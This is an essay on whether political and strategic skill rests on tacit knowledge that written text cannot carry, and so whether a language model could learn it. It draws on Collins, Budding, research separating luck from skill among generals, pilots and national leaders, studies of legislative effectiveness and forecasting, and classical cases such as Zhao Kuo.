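Collective tacit knowledge consists of the shared understandings that people acquire by living in a society. Collins does not foresee anyone putting it into words, though he allows that some genius may prove him wrong. Collins and Thorne compare a salute with a greeting. A soldier can salute correctly by making the same movement each time, but a greeting has to vary with the company, and the same gesture in the wrong setting can come across as a joke, as hostility or as madness. An MP needs similar knowledge to judge how openly she can criticise her leader before colleagues treat it as a bid for the job,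 because that limit changes with what they think.

The philosopher Stephen Turner doubts that groups share tacit knowledge. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he asks how the same unspoken thing could get into many heads. Two MPs may agree that a speech went too far, though one learned the limit from a scandal in the 1990s and the other from a telling-off last spring. On Turner's view, each has his own habit, and they can get along as long as those habits lead them to similar enough judgements. Turner's *Introduction* (2014), an essay on tacit knowledge, notes that Collins wants an account for the "ontologically bashful", presumably one without the collective consciousness proposed by the sociologist Émile Durkheim.

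If Turner is right, there is no collective knowledge for text to leave out. A language model could form habits from different examples and still reach much the same verdicts, just as two MPs do. That would undermine the claim that only a member of the society can have this knowledge, though it still would not be easy to get, since each MP's habits formed partly through other people's reactions to what he did. Turner's view also makes it easier to check whether an outsider has learned enough, by testing whether he can predict how members will react to a speech that none of them has heard yet.

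### Experts who only talk

Collins puts less weight on hands-on practice than Oakeshott did. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, argues that a person can learn a community's language without the bodily experience on which that language depends. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. Collins himself, who has never been a physicist, spent 45 years among physicists who study gravitational waves. He reports that he twice passed an imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden member of a group and a hidden outsider and tries to tell them apart.

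Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, says that in some senses "language contains practice". This supports the case for learning from text, probably more in politics than in physics. Someone who can only talk like a physicist cannot build a detector. But bargaining, flattering and threatening are mostly talk, so a person who had fully mastered the language of a parliamentary party would already have much of the skill. A veteran political correspondent who has never stood for office may be an example.

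Collins does not think language models have this kind of fluency, because it comes from immersion in a group's spoken conversation. In the 2024 essay he compares a model with a child. A child first learns to talk in a small, trusting group, usually a family, whose members call the same things by the same names and correct each other's falsehoods. The child meets the disputes and fabrications of the wider world only later. A model starts with writing, much of it from the internet, where cranks may post more than the people they disagree with. Collins describes the later reinforcement learning from human scores as an attempt to socialise the model in retrospect.

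The essay began from ChatGPT inventing books and attributing them to Collins. An anonymous referee told him that a later version no longer did this, and Collins replied that he wanted to know how the developers had fixed it. He also admitted that he was not up to date with the technology. Whether or not the problem is fixed, his worry about sources applies to politics, because the MPs who brief journalists about a plot may not be the ones whose votes will decide it.

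Collins and Thorne argue more specifically that physicists' judgements about which papers to take seriously are almost entirely tacit, and that physicists learn to make them by talking in closed groups that do not include language models. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper by a university professor that attacked the standard type of detector, and they chose to ignore it. From their answers and his own knowledge of the field, he compiled eight reasons for this, including the paper's style, a journal they had never heard of, the author's few achievements, and a suspicious pattern of citations.

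The list itself counts against part of this claim, because once Collins asked, most of the reasons could be stated in a few plain words, and an outsider could check several of them. How much weight to give each reason remains tacit. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" from written sources alone. They do not report asking a model to judge the paper, which would have been the obvious test.

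In April 2025 Collins and Thorne instead tested 20 models on a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which contains a car and the other two goats. The host opens another box, reveals a goat and offers a switch, which would raise the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In the variant, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching, whereas the ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. They had discarded four other human replies, two of which gave an answer without an explanation. The models they tested are now about 20 months old.

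Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail on questions people have not yet discussed in writing, and that much of the models' apparent progress comes from absorbing new discussion. Their paper contains a counterexample. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser found that ChatGPT still recommended switching in the Monty Hall problem when the doors were made of glass. Later versions got this right, perhaps because people had written about it. But ChatGPT also correctly answered a new variant that Collins made up, in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way in. Collins and Thorne call this a puzzle. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned something more general than the answer to Fraser's question.

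Too much text on a subject can also cause errors. When someone asked GPT-4o about a cat that was already dead when it went into Schrödinger's box, the model put the chance of finding it alive at 50%. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing, because the famous version of a problem obscures the details of the actual one. An adviser who has read many accounts of Margaret Thatcher's fall could make the same mistake about the next leadership challenge. *More problems of large language models* (2026), a sequel to the 2024 essay, sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds and attributes most of them to where the models get their information.

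The political conversations that models miss increasingly take place in writing. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation once people have got to know each other face to face. When MPs plot in a private messaging group, they produce a near-complete transcript of the kind of talk that Collins thinks matters most. A learner lacks this transcript because it is private, but a leak or a court order could make it available.

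### Tacit rules inside a network

The philosopher Céline Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that language models can already have tacit knowledge, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies gave the term in 1990. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it looks the rule up in a store. It merely conforms to the rule if its behaviour happens to match. It has tacit knowledge of the rule if nobody could read the rule off the system directly, but something inside the system corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour.

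Davies set three conditions for a system to have tacit knowledge of a rule. First, its inputs and outputs must mean something, as sentences do. Second, it must be causally systematic, which means that a single internal mechanism handles all the cases that fall under the rule. A network meets this condition if it uses one mechanism to answer every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, rather than memorising each question separately. Third, the inputs that fall under the rule must share some internal property that engages the mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks fail this last condition, because a network represents "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that modern language models represent words of similar meaning by similar lists of numbers, and that this similarity is enough to engage the same mechanism.

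Her evidence comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They found the part of the network that seemed to store a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, and edited it to put the tower in another city. The model then gave the new answer even when the question was worded differently, and most unrelated facts did not change. In one case it described walking past the Brandenburg Gate to reach the tower. If the network had memorised separate sentences, the edit would have changed its answer only for the sentence the researchers edited.

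Budding acknowledges limits to this evidence. The edits sometimes spread too far or not far enough, and Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing other places in the network worked about as well, so the method may not identify where a fact is stored. She also notes that GPT-J is an early model, but thinks it reasonable to expect the same of later ones.

Her argument does answer one suspicion about learning from text, which is that the learner can only recite what it has learned and not use it. Ryle distinguished the "museum-possession" of knowledge from its "workshop-possession". A man who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but cannot use it to work out any other distance has only museum-possession of it. The edited model used its false belief about the tower to answer new questions, so it had workshop-possession of that belief, at least to some extent.

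But Davies's sense of "tacit" concerns how a system stores a rule, not whether anyone ever wrote the rule down. Thousands of documents state where the Eiffel Tower is, so Meng's experiments do not show that a model can recover what its sources left out. They also do not show that a model that can answer questions about a city can outmanoeuvre a rival who fights back. Budding does not claim that they show either. Her approach does suggest a way to study political judgement. If a model can tell bluffing rebels from serious ones, researchers could look for a single mechanism behind those verdicts, alter it, and see whether all of them change together. If they did, the model would have a tacit rule about bluffing in Davies's sense, whether or not any whip could state it. The experiment would not show whether the rule was a good one.

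### What only looks like tacit knowledge

Collins counts secrets as relational tacit knowledge, but in politics it is clearer to treat them as a separate category. The figures on Stuart Anderson's spreadsheet, for example, were private but explicit. They also went out of date quickly, since a list of waverers that is accurate on Monday may be wrong by Wednesday. Publishing such a list in a memoir ten years later gives readers an example to learn from but does not help with a current vote. A language model whose training data end in the spring would need a briefing on who is wavering in the autumn, and so would a brilliant whip who had been away all summer.

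Standing comes from a person's position and record, and is not a kind of knowledge. If the plotter promises Owen a place in the cabinet, the promise is worth something because she may soon be able to keep it and has kept others. A stranger could send him the same words and get no reply.

We could test which of these explains an insider's success by giving her notes to a capable outsider. If he then does as well as she does, her advantage was private information. If he still misjudges Owen, she probably has tacit knowledge that he lacks. If he judges Owen correctly but Owen won't take his calls, he lacks standing.

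### Replacing a party leader

Collins's list of eight reasons for ignoring a physics paper suggests examining political skill by splitting one task into parts and asking whether text contains the knowledge each part requires. Suppose the plotter's party has 300 MPs. The party holds a secret ballot on its leader if 45 of them request one in writing, and the leader must go if at least 151 vote against him. To succeed, the plotter and her friends need roughly the following.

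| Ability | What kind of thing it is | Could text carry it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the rules of the contest | Explicit knowledge | Yes. The party's rulebook and the newspapers explain them. |
| Counting supporters | Private, perishable facts | Only if someone shares the list, and only for a few days. |
| Discounting promises | Mostly relational tacit knowledge | Partly. Old lists of pledges would help, but a secret ballot hides who broke them. |
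| Reading a hesitant ally | Somatic and collective tacit knowledge, plus private facts about him | Partly. A transcript keeps his words and usually loses the pause. A recording keeps both. |
| Judging how far criticism can go before it looks disloyal | Collective tacit knowledge | Partly. Commentators discuss breaches, but the limit moves. |
| Choosing the day | Collective tacit knowledge and perishable facts | Partly. Histories give the day that plotters chose and seldom the days they rejected. |
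| Drafting a resignation letter that starts a revolt | Tacit skill in using words | Largely. Newspapers print such letters and report the reaction. |
| Keeping a straight face when the whips ask | Somatic tacit knowledge | No, though a plotter who works by message hardly needs it. |
| Making a promise of office that people believe | Standing | No. Text can record who has standing but cannot confer it. |

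Some of these classifications are open to dispute. Choosing the day, for instance, may require tacit knowledge only in close calls, such as judging whether colleagues are angry enough to do more than grumble, although practitioners describe this kind of timing as pure instinct. If the party has just lost a by-election and the leader is abroad, anyone who reads the news can see the opportunity.

The outcome of a leadership vote can depend on a small judgement about how far to discount MPs' promises. Suppose 160 MPs have promised to vote against the leader and nobody else will. If 95% of them keep their word, the plotter gets 152 votes and wins. If 90% do, she gets 144 and loses, and probably ruins her career. The list of names and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, so someone has to know how often this party's MPs break such promises.

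The skill of judging promises is missing from text for an unusual reason, which is that even insiders have little evidence about who kept their word. After a secret ballot, they know the total but not who lied, much as Hart's office had to guess at the letters of no confidence. A learner that has only text can therefore be useful here without judging promises perfectly, as long as it does as well as people who never find out whether most promises were kept.

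No one needs every ability in the table. Hart relied on Anderson for the count, and a challenger can have one friend who drafts letters and another who drinks with the undecided. A language model with no standing could work for someone who has plenty, and each evening she could tell the model what Owen had said and how long he took to say it. Her description would leave things out, and she might not know which of them mattered.

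## Is there a political skill at all, and does experience build it?

The argument that text lacks the tacit knowledge behind political and strategic skill assumes that some people are better than others at politics and war, and that practice made them better. Both assumptions need evidence, because success can also come from luck.

### Five battles in a row

According to a well-known story, the physicist Enrico Fermi once asked General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build an atomic bomb, how many generals were great. Groves said about three in a hundred, and that a general who had won five major battles in a row counted as great. Fermi replied that if the armies are evenly matched, each battle is like a coin toss, so a general's chance of winning five in a row is (1/2)⁵, or one in 32, which is about three in a hundred. Luck alone would produce as many great generals as Groves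 thought there were. The conversation may never have happened. Hunter's *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?* cites a book by the military historian John Keegan, who presents it only as a story.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that skill is absent. Suppose half of all generals win 60% of their battles and the other half win 40%. Then 7.8% of the better generals and 1.0% of the worse ones would win five in a row, which makes 4.4% of all generals. Groves was giving an impression, so he could hardly have told 4.4% from 3.1%. Yet 88% of the generals with five straight wins would come from the better half. Testing for skill therefore requires finding out whether past winners go on winning more often than others, which counting winning streaks cannot show.

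Simkin and Roychowdhury try this in *Theory of aces* for German fighter pilots of the First World War, whose records are good enough. The most successful, Manfred von Richthofen, won 80 fights before he lost one and died. If each fight had been a coin toss, the chance of winning 80 in a row would be about one in 10²⁴. But German pilots had 6,759 credited victories and only 810 defeats in which the pilot died or was captured, so they lost about 10.7% of their recorded fights. A pilot with those average odds would win 80 in a row about once in 8,500 tries. Among 2,894 such pilots, the chance that at least one would do it is 29%.

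The pilots did differ in their chances, however. About 25% lost their first recorded fight, 7% of those who reached a fifth fight lost it, and after about ten fights the rate settled at around 3%. Weaker pilots may have died early, and survivors may have learned, but Simkin and Roychowdhury say that nobody can tell from these records how much each contributed. Assuming that no one learned, they estimate that Richthofen was in the top 27% of pilots for skill, and they conclude that the leading aces owed their scores mostly to luck. That seems fair when comparing Richthofen with other good pilots. But his estimated chance of losing a fight was 2.5%, a tenth of the average for first fights, so ability or experience made a large difference between good pilots and bad ones. Political skill could follow the same pattern, with a wide gap between novices and competent politicians and a much narrower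 one between competent politicians and famous ones.

### Leaders who died in office

The ideal experiment on national leaders would replace some of them at random and see what changed. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, came close by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the state of the economy. They excluded assassinations because their timing may be related to it. Among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 usable deaths. For each, they compared average growth in income per person over the five years before the death with that over the five years after.

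Average growth would change slightly after a leader's death even if leaders made no difference. The variance of that change would be 2σ²/T, where σ is the standard deviation of annual growth and T is the number of years in each period, before and after the death. If leaders do differ, and their quality is unrelated to that of their predecessors, replacing one with another adds 2θ² to the variance, where θ is how much a leader one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth. The ratio of the total variance to the variance from chance alone is then 1 + Tθ²/σ². Jones and Olken found a ratio of 1.31. With T at five years and σ at six percentage points, θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a large effect. When they pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected.

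Jones and Olken found the effect in autocracies, where θ was about 2.1 points, but detected none in democracies. Among autocrats, it was strongest where no party or legislature constrained the leader.

So who rules can matter a great deal, but this is poor evidence of political skill. Mao Zedong was very good at keeping power but bad for growth. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under him and by 5.9% a year after he died.

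Deaths in office are rare, so Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, devised a test that uses every change of leader. For example, if Anna leads a country for two years and Boris leads it for the third, the first two years should resemble each other more than the last two do if leaders matter. Berry and Fowler measured how much of the variation in an outcome they could explain by who was in charge. They then shuffled the order of the leaders within each country many times, keeping each leader's time in office in one block, and checked how often a shuffled order explained more of the variation than the real one.

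For economic growth since 1876, the real leaders explained 27.5% of the variation. The shuffled leaders explained 24.4% on average, so a historian could easily credit leaders with ups and downs that would have happened anyway. But only three of 1,000 shuffles explained more than the real order did, so the small difference was probably not due to chance. Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders account for about a quarter of the variation in growth within countries. Like Jones and Olken, they found little evidence of an effect in countries that had always been democracies.

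Berry and Fowler's results for other jobs vary widely. American governors seemed to make no difference to incomes or employment in their states, but they did affect how much revenue the state raised, how much federal aid it received and how much property crime it had. Mayors had no detectable effect on anything measured, including crime. Chief executives of large companies affected one outcome out of nine, the amount of cash the firm held. If the nine tests are independent, there is a 37% chance of at least one such result by luck. Sports coaches had clear effects in every sport they examined. Miller, in *Swineherds and Hogs on Ice*, applied Berry and Fowler's method to the chief judges of state supreme courts and found no evidence that a chief judge's personal qualities affected how often the court agreed.

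The result on federal aid comes closest to measuring political skill in the sense at issue here, because a governor has to get the money from other politicians. Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between governors explain about 18% of the variation in aid. Some of that could reflect how much each governor wanted the money or whether they had friends in Washington, rather than skill.

A null result is also ambiguous, because the test compares only people who got the job. A mayor chosen at random from the public might do terribly, but the test would still find nothing if parties and voters reliably chose people of similar ability. Berry and Fowler raise the possibility of such selection for democracies and for companies.

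Even where leaders clearly matter, it is hard to say which ones are good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much individual national leaders contributed to growth and found a statistically significant effect for only a few. Berry and Fowler illustrate the problem with American football. Adam Walsh's 1945 season was the best first season of any coach in the professional league. In simulated leagues where all coaches were equally good, at least one coach did as well as Walsh 62% of the time. They could not distinguish any coach from a lucky one until he had completed five seasons. A politician who fights one election every four or five years may retire before anyone, including the politician, has enough evidence to tell skill from luck.

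### Rising to power more than once

The AI safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel doubts that extraordinary political talent exists, and therefore that a very intelligent AI system would have it. He observes that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and that hardly anyone has done so repeatedly in different political settings. If they had a general talent for politics, some of them should have done this. He thinks most of them succeeded because they were the right person at the right moment. He also argues that the fields in which a few people can outclass everyone else, such as chess and mathematics, tend to have clear rules, clear measures of success and little noise. Politics is noisy, and people resist attempts to manipulate them.

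The lack of repeated success is weaker evidence against political skill than it looks, because few people get a second attempt. Suppose one adult in a million ever governs a country, and a brilliant politician is 10,000 times as likely to do so as the average person. She would have a 1% chance of governing one country and a one in 10,000 chance of governing two unrelated countries, even if she had time for both careers and the second country let foreigners stand. Some politicians have prospered under very different regimes. Talleyrand was foreign minister of France under the Directory, Napoleon and the restored Bourbons, and then ambassador in London for the king who replaced them. But a few careers like his would probably occur by luck among so many politicians.

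Lower-ranking politicians change institutions more often, and in the United States researchers can follow them from state legislatures to Congress. Political scientists score these legislators by how many bills they introduce, how far the bills get and how important they are. According to *Effective State Legislator to Effective Congressional Representative* (2020), members who had been highly effective in a professional state legislature were also more successful in Congress than less effective colleagues from similar legislatures. They introduced more bills and got more of the important ones through. Part-time "citizen" legislatures seemed to prepare members less well. Thomsen, Treul and colleagues found in *Legislative Effectiveness, Progressive Ambition, and Electoral Success* (2025) that effective state lawmakers are also more likely to reach Congress.

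These results count against the strongest version of Gietelink Oldenziel's argument, since some of these legislators' ability seems to have survived the move. On David Hugh-Jones's question about the town planner who moves from Leeds to Bristol, they suggest that skill carries over when the new workplace resembles the old one. Neither result shows that a successful congressman could have risen in the court of Louis XIV. Gietelink Oldenziel may also be right that politics has a low ceiling on skill, because noise makes skill harder to learn as well as harder to see.

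### What years in office do

The best evidence that politicians improve with practice comes from North Carolina, where a research centre has regularly asked legislators, lobbyists and reporters to rate how effective each member of the state legislature is. These ratings agree closely with scores that researchers later calculated from the progress of members' bills, which suggests that they reflect ability more than fame.

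Padró i Miquel and Snyder (2006), in *Legislative Effectiveness and Legislative Careers*, used the ratings to follow the same people from one term to the next. Effectiveness rose sharply over the first few terms and had not declined even by the ninth. The rise remained after they allowed for party and for positions such as committee chairs. Following individuals also let them check whether the average rose only because weaker members lost their seats or retired, which Simkin and Roychowdhury could not do for the pilots. They concluded that members were learning by doing. More talented members also moved into powerful positions faster.

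What the members learned is less clear. A fourth-term legislator knows the rules of procedure, which are in print. She may have developed a feel for when a committee is ready to compromise, which would be tacit knowledge. She has probably done favours for many other members, which gives her standing. Because all three would raise her rating, studies of lobbyists are a better way to separate contacts from knowledge.

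Experience gained outside the legislature seems to help much less. Hansen and Treul (2024) found that general experience in government and politics gave state legislators no consistent advantage in making laws. State senators were more effective, though, if they had first served in the lower house of the same legislature. This supports the idea that the useful knowledge is fairly specific to each legislature.

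Term limits force out the most experienced legislators, but they are not a clean test of what experience contributes because they also change members' incentives. Fouirnaies and Hall's *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* follows American state legislators into their final permitted term. The legislators sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes than before, despite having more experience. In states that let members return after a break, the drop was much larger among those who never ran again. Term limits may also affect the character of a legislature. Fouirnaies and Hall cite a 2020 study by Olson and Rogowski, which found that the limits increased polarization.

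Length of term can affect performance for a similar reason. Dal Bó and Rossi, in *Term Length and Political Performance*, studied members of Argentina's Congress who had received longer or shorter terms by lot. Those with longer terms got more done in both chambers, possibly because they had more time to see the results of their work. A new politician who expects to leave soon may learn little because there is no point in learning, even if there is a great deal to learn in the chamber.

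Not everyone needs a long apprenticeship. William Pitt the Younger became British prime minister in 1783, at the age of 24, and held the office for nearly 19 years in all. His father had also been prime minister, so he may have learned political skill at home, unlike the sons of Pericles.

### Two presidents and the same advisers

Elizabeth Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, argues that hiring experienced advisers is a poor remedy for a leader's own inexperience. She compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. George H. W. Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, director of the CIA and vice president before he became president. His son George W. Bush had almost no background in foreign policy. Several of the same people advised both, including Dick Cheney and Colin Powell.

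Saunders describes three ways the president's own experience matters. Advisers to an experienced president prepare more carefully because they expect informed questions, and they have less freedom to define the problem. An experienced president is also secure enough to hear out a dissenter, while an inexperienced one may fear that a famous adviser will overshadow him.

In October 1990, Cheney and Powell closely questioned a plan to attack Iraqi forces and judged parts of it unwise. When the elder Bush saw it the next day, he agreed that the army was not ready. In March 2003, the younger Bush asked his commander about plans for governing Iraq after the invasion. The commander replied that there would be "lord mayors" in the main cities and towns, and Bush seemed satisfied. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, controlled the planning and wanted to show what a small force could do. No one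 adequately tested his optimistic assumptions about what would follow.

Saunders borrows an idea from Steven Callander, who studies how politicians delegate to experts. In simple models of delegation, an expert knows one fact that the politician does not, such as the size of an enemy's army. Once the expert reveals it, the politician knows as much as the expert. Callander calls this kind of expertise invertible. When policy is complex, expertise is not invertible, and a politician who hears one recommendation still cannot work out what to do if circumstances change. Saunders argues that briefings could not give the younger Bush a full understanding of the risks in Iraq, because he would have needed to know which questions to ask.

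This does not clearly support the view that political judgement is tacit, because by experience Saunders means substantive knowledge of foreign policy. She distinguishes this knowledge from skill in organising and bargaining, and she counts education among the ways to acquire it. Much of what the younger Bush lacked was probably in print. A president who had read widely about military occupations might have asked where the lord mayors would get police.

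Two cases also cannot prove much. The attacks of September 2001 came between them, and Saunders acknowledges that it is hard to separate inexperience from a preference for aggressive policies. Cheney and his colleagues had 12 more years of experience in 2003 than in 1991, yet they still made serious mistakes. The younger Bush's later years in office fit her theory better. By 2007, when he sent more troops to Iraq, he was questioning his advisers much more and overruling some of them.

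### Experienced people who predict badly

Much of the evidence on experts is less favorable than the ratings from North Carolina. Over some two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In a 2005 book, he reported that on average they did barely better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists did little better in their own fields than well-informed outsiders. Saunders notes that Tetlock still considers a base of knowledge important, and that researchers in the Good Judgment Project, a later forecasting competition, found that people who knew more about politics forecast better.

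Tetlock's experts mostly watched politics rather than practising it. David Broockman and colleagues (2024) tested practitioners on a task much closer to their work. They used survey experiments to measure how much 172 political messages changed people's minds, and asked campaign professionals and members of the public to predict which would work best. The professionals did barely better than chance and little better than the public. If persuasion is the central political skill, this suggests that campaigns do little to teach it. But the experiments only tested choosing messages for thousands of strangers, which is a different task from persuading one colleague face to face.

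Experience can even coincide with worse predictions. Aticus Peterson and Andy Wu (2021) studied 314 entrepreneurs who crowdfunded 722 projects and announced delivery dates for them. With each successive project, the entrepreneurs missed their deadline by nearly six more weeks. Peterson and Wu explain that they had learned how to make a better product and kept adding to it, which created complications they did not foresee. The entrepreneurs may well have become better at their work even as their forecasts got worse. A minister who has passed three modest reforms and now attempts a grand one could make the same mistake.

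### When to trust a hunch

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of confident experts, beginning with his own useless predictions of which Israeli soldiers would make good officers. Gary Klein, by contrast, had studied fire commanders who knew what to do in a burning building without comparing options. In a joint paper in 2009, they tried to establish where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed.

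They treat intuition as recognition. Something in a situation resembles cases the expert has met before, and memory supplies the answer. Such intuition can be trustworthy if the setting is regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen or what to do, and if the person has had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and some detect infections before blood tests do. People who forecast political events many years ahead cannot meet both, because the cues they would need do not exist.

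A setting can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and war as examples, because good moves in both still reliably improve the odds. The quick eye that Clausewitz described could therefore be a real skill. They also warn that feedback can mislead, citing a doctor who felt patients' tongues to predict who would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease. Similarly, a party leader who treats a loyal colleague as a traitor may provoke a betrayal that seems to confirm the suspicion.

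People form confident impressions whether or not the conditions hold, so their confidence is not evidence that the conditions are met. The same person can also have reliable intuitions about one part of a job and unreliable ones about another. So it makes more sense to ask which political tasks meet the conditions than to ask whether politicians are experts.

| Task | Is the setting regular? | Is feedback quick and clear? | What practice should build |
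|---|---|---|---|
| Counting votes before an open vote | Fairly. The same members vote again and again. | Yes. The names come out within hours. | Reliable judgement |
| Steering a bill through a committee | Fairly. Procedures and members change slowly. | Mostly, within weeks. | Reliable judgement |
| Estimating support in a secret ballot | Perhaps | No. Insiders learn the total at best. | More confidence than accuracy |
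| Bargaining face to face | Partly. Opponents adapt. | Quick but incomplete. Nobody learns what the other side would have accepted. | Good reading of moods, less certain judgement of terms |
| Choosing a campaign message | Weakly | No, unless the campaign runs an experiment. | Little |
| Timing a leadership challenge | Weakly. Each case differs. | Clear, but once or twice in a career. | Little from one's own cases |
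| Planning the occupation of a country | Weakly | No. Results take years and people dispute the causes. | Little |

These judgements are rough, but they fit the evidence reasonably well. North Carolina's legislators improved at work they repeated every session with mostly the same people. The campaign professionals in Broockman's study rarely find out what a particular message did, because an election result combines the effects of every message with those of everything else. The entrepreneurs in Peterson and Wu's study got clear feedback about their deadlines, but then changed the kind of project they attempted.

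Simon Hart's memories of the whips' office also fit this pattern. The office was much better at forecasting rebellions in open votes than at guessing how many Conservative MPs had secretly asked for a vote of no confidence. The whips and MPs were the same in both cases, but only open votes let the whips check their forecasts against a list of names.

The sorting also narrows the argument about text. If a task gives practitioners no useful feedback, they develop little skill at it, and a learner who has only read about it is not missing much. Such a learner may even do better at timing a leadership challenge, because a library holds hundreds of cases and a veteran remembers two or three. Kahneman and Klein note that when cues are weak but real, simple statistical formulas often outperform experts because the formulas apply the cues consistently. The argument from tacit knowledge is therefore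 strongest for frequent, close-up work such as counting votes, bargaining and managing a committee, and much weaker for grand strategy, where people are most inclined to speak of political genius.

### Tacit knowledge as a test score

All these studies infer skill from results. The psychologist Robert Sternberg and his colleagues tried to measure tacit knowledge directly. They interviewed successful people about lessons they had learned at work without being taught, and turned the lessons into short written scenarios, each with a list of possible responses. In one, a manager in his second year wants to rise quickly to the top of the company, and the test taker rates how much various steps would help, such as appearing in a discussion on local television. Test takers score higher the closer their ratings are to those of experts.

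Richard Wagner and Sternberg (1990) gave such a test to 45 managers on a leadership course. Scores correlated at 0.61 with performance in a simulation of running a company, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. IQ correlated at 0.38. The test's result is impressive, but with only 45 people its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 0.8.

Jennifer Hedlund, Sternberg and colleagues (2003) then tested 562 American army officers at three levels of command, and compared their scores with ratings of their leadership by superiors and other officers. The correlations were mostly small, ranging from about 0.14 among platoon leaders to about 0.42 among battalion commanders, of whom there were only 31. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores can account for between 2% and 18% of the differences in ratings. Officers at higher levels tended to score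 better, but those who had spent longer in their current post did not, perhaps because the army promotes its best officers sooner.

Sternberg built a larger theory on such results. He held that practical intelligence is distinct from the general intelligence that IQ tests measure, and at least as useful for predicting success in life. The intelligence researcher Linda Gottfredson (2003) objected that he relied on a few small studies and reported them selectively. Many of his subjects were managers or students at selective universities. Nearly all of them were bright, so IQ could not explain much of the difference between them, just as height explains little about who scores most on a professional basketball team. Much larger bodies of research across many occupations show that general intelligence predicts job performance, and predicts it better in more complex jobs. Gottfredson also thought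 that Sternberg's tests resembled ordinary tests of job knowledge, which bright people acquire faster.

Gottfredson's criticisms seriously weaken the claim that practical intelligence is a separate and equal ability, but they do much less to weaken the claim that people learn useful things at work without being taught them. If she is right that general intelligence helps people pick up such knowledge, it is more likely that a capable newcomer could catch up.

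The form of the tests matters as much as the scores in judging what text can hold. Sternberg's team got some tacit knowledge onto paper by asking for judgements instead of rules, as the police did with Polanyi's witness. But they could capture only judgements that a written scenario can prompt. An officer might choose the best reply to an angry sergeant from a printed list and still say it in a tone that made things worse.

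## How have people who learned strategy from books fared?

In 107 BC the Roman soldier Gaius Marius, whose family had never held high office, won the consulship and took over a war in North Africa. Sallust, in *The War with Jugurtha*, has him tell a crowd that some noble consuls started reading histories and Greek treatises on war only after their election. Marius calls them "preposterous creatures" and says he has seen or done everything they know from reading. People have argued about books and experience ever since by naming well-read leaders who failed or succeeded.

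Sallust composed the speech more than sixty years later, as ancient historians commonly did. Later chapters of the same book also undermine its moral. The war ended when Marius's deputy Sulla persuaded an African king to hand over the enemy leader, Jugurtha, not when Marius won a battle. Sallust says that Sulla was deeply read in Greek and Latin, arrived in Africa knowing nothing of war, and soon became the most skilful man in the army, though he learned war in Marius's camp rather than from books.

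The Greek historian Polybius, who had commanded cavalry, thought that books and practice could both teach generalship. In a passage quoted in Laudator Temporis Acti's *How to Become a General* (2021), he lists three reasonable ways to learn it: studying histories, systematic instruction from experienced men, and practice. He complains that the generals of the Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities, knew nothing of any of them. The Greek for the second way refers to what experienced men hand down, which is closer to Oakeshott's apprenticeship. Parallel Narratives' *Polybius Describes How to Assess the Characteristics of Good Leaders* instead translates it as reading specialists' treatises.

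### Readers who failed

Plato made two disastrous trips to Syracuse, a powerful Greek city in Sicily. In 367 BC Dion, a relative of the new tyrant Dionysius II, invited him to educate the young man. Dionysius banished Dion within months. Plato went back in 361 hoping to reconcile them and became a virtual prisoner until friends in southern Italy sent a ship for him. The main source is the *Seventh Letter*, a defense of Plato's conduct written in his name, which some scholars consider a forgery. Its writer says he went partly because he was ashamed to seem a man of mere words. But Plato went as a tutor rather than a contender for power, and even Dion, who had spent most of his life at that court, could not manage Dionysius.

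China's standard example of a strategist who learned from books is Zhao Kuo, whose story is behind a common saying about fighting wars on paper, according to Teacup Media's *Saying*. In 260 BC the states of Zhao and Qin were fighting at Changping. The veteran general Lian Po had failed to drive Qin back, so the king of Zhao replaced him with Zhao Kuo, a famous general's son who had studied military books since boyhood. In 5000yan's retelling, *Glue the Peg, Play the Zither*, he could out-argue even his father about tactics. A senior minister warned that appointing him for his reputation was like gluing down the tuning pegs of a zither. Zhao Kuo attacked, and the Qin army drew him forward and cut his supply line. After 46 days he died trying to break out.

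The classic account of Zhao Kuo's defeat is by Sima Qian, who wrote about 170 years after the battle. The Japanese scholar Sugiyama argues that Sima's chapter uses its subjects to illustrate a theme and adds Zhao Kuo as the counter-example. Sima's history also gives reasons for the defeat that have little to do with books. Qin had secretly given command to Bai Qi, one of the ablest generals of the age. Bai Qi later said that more than half of Qin's soldiers had died, so Zhao Kuo's army must have fought hard.

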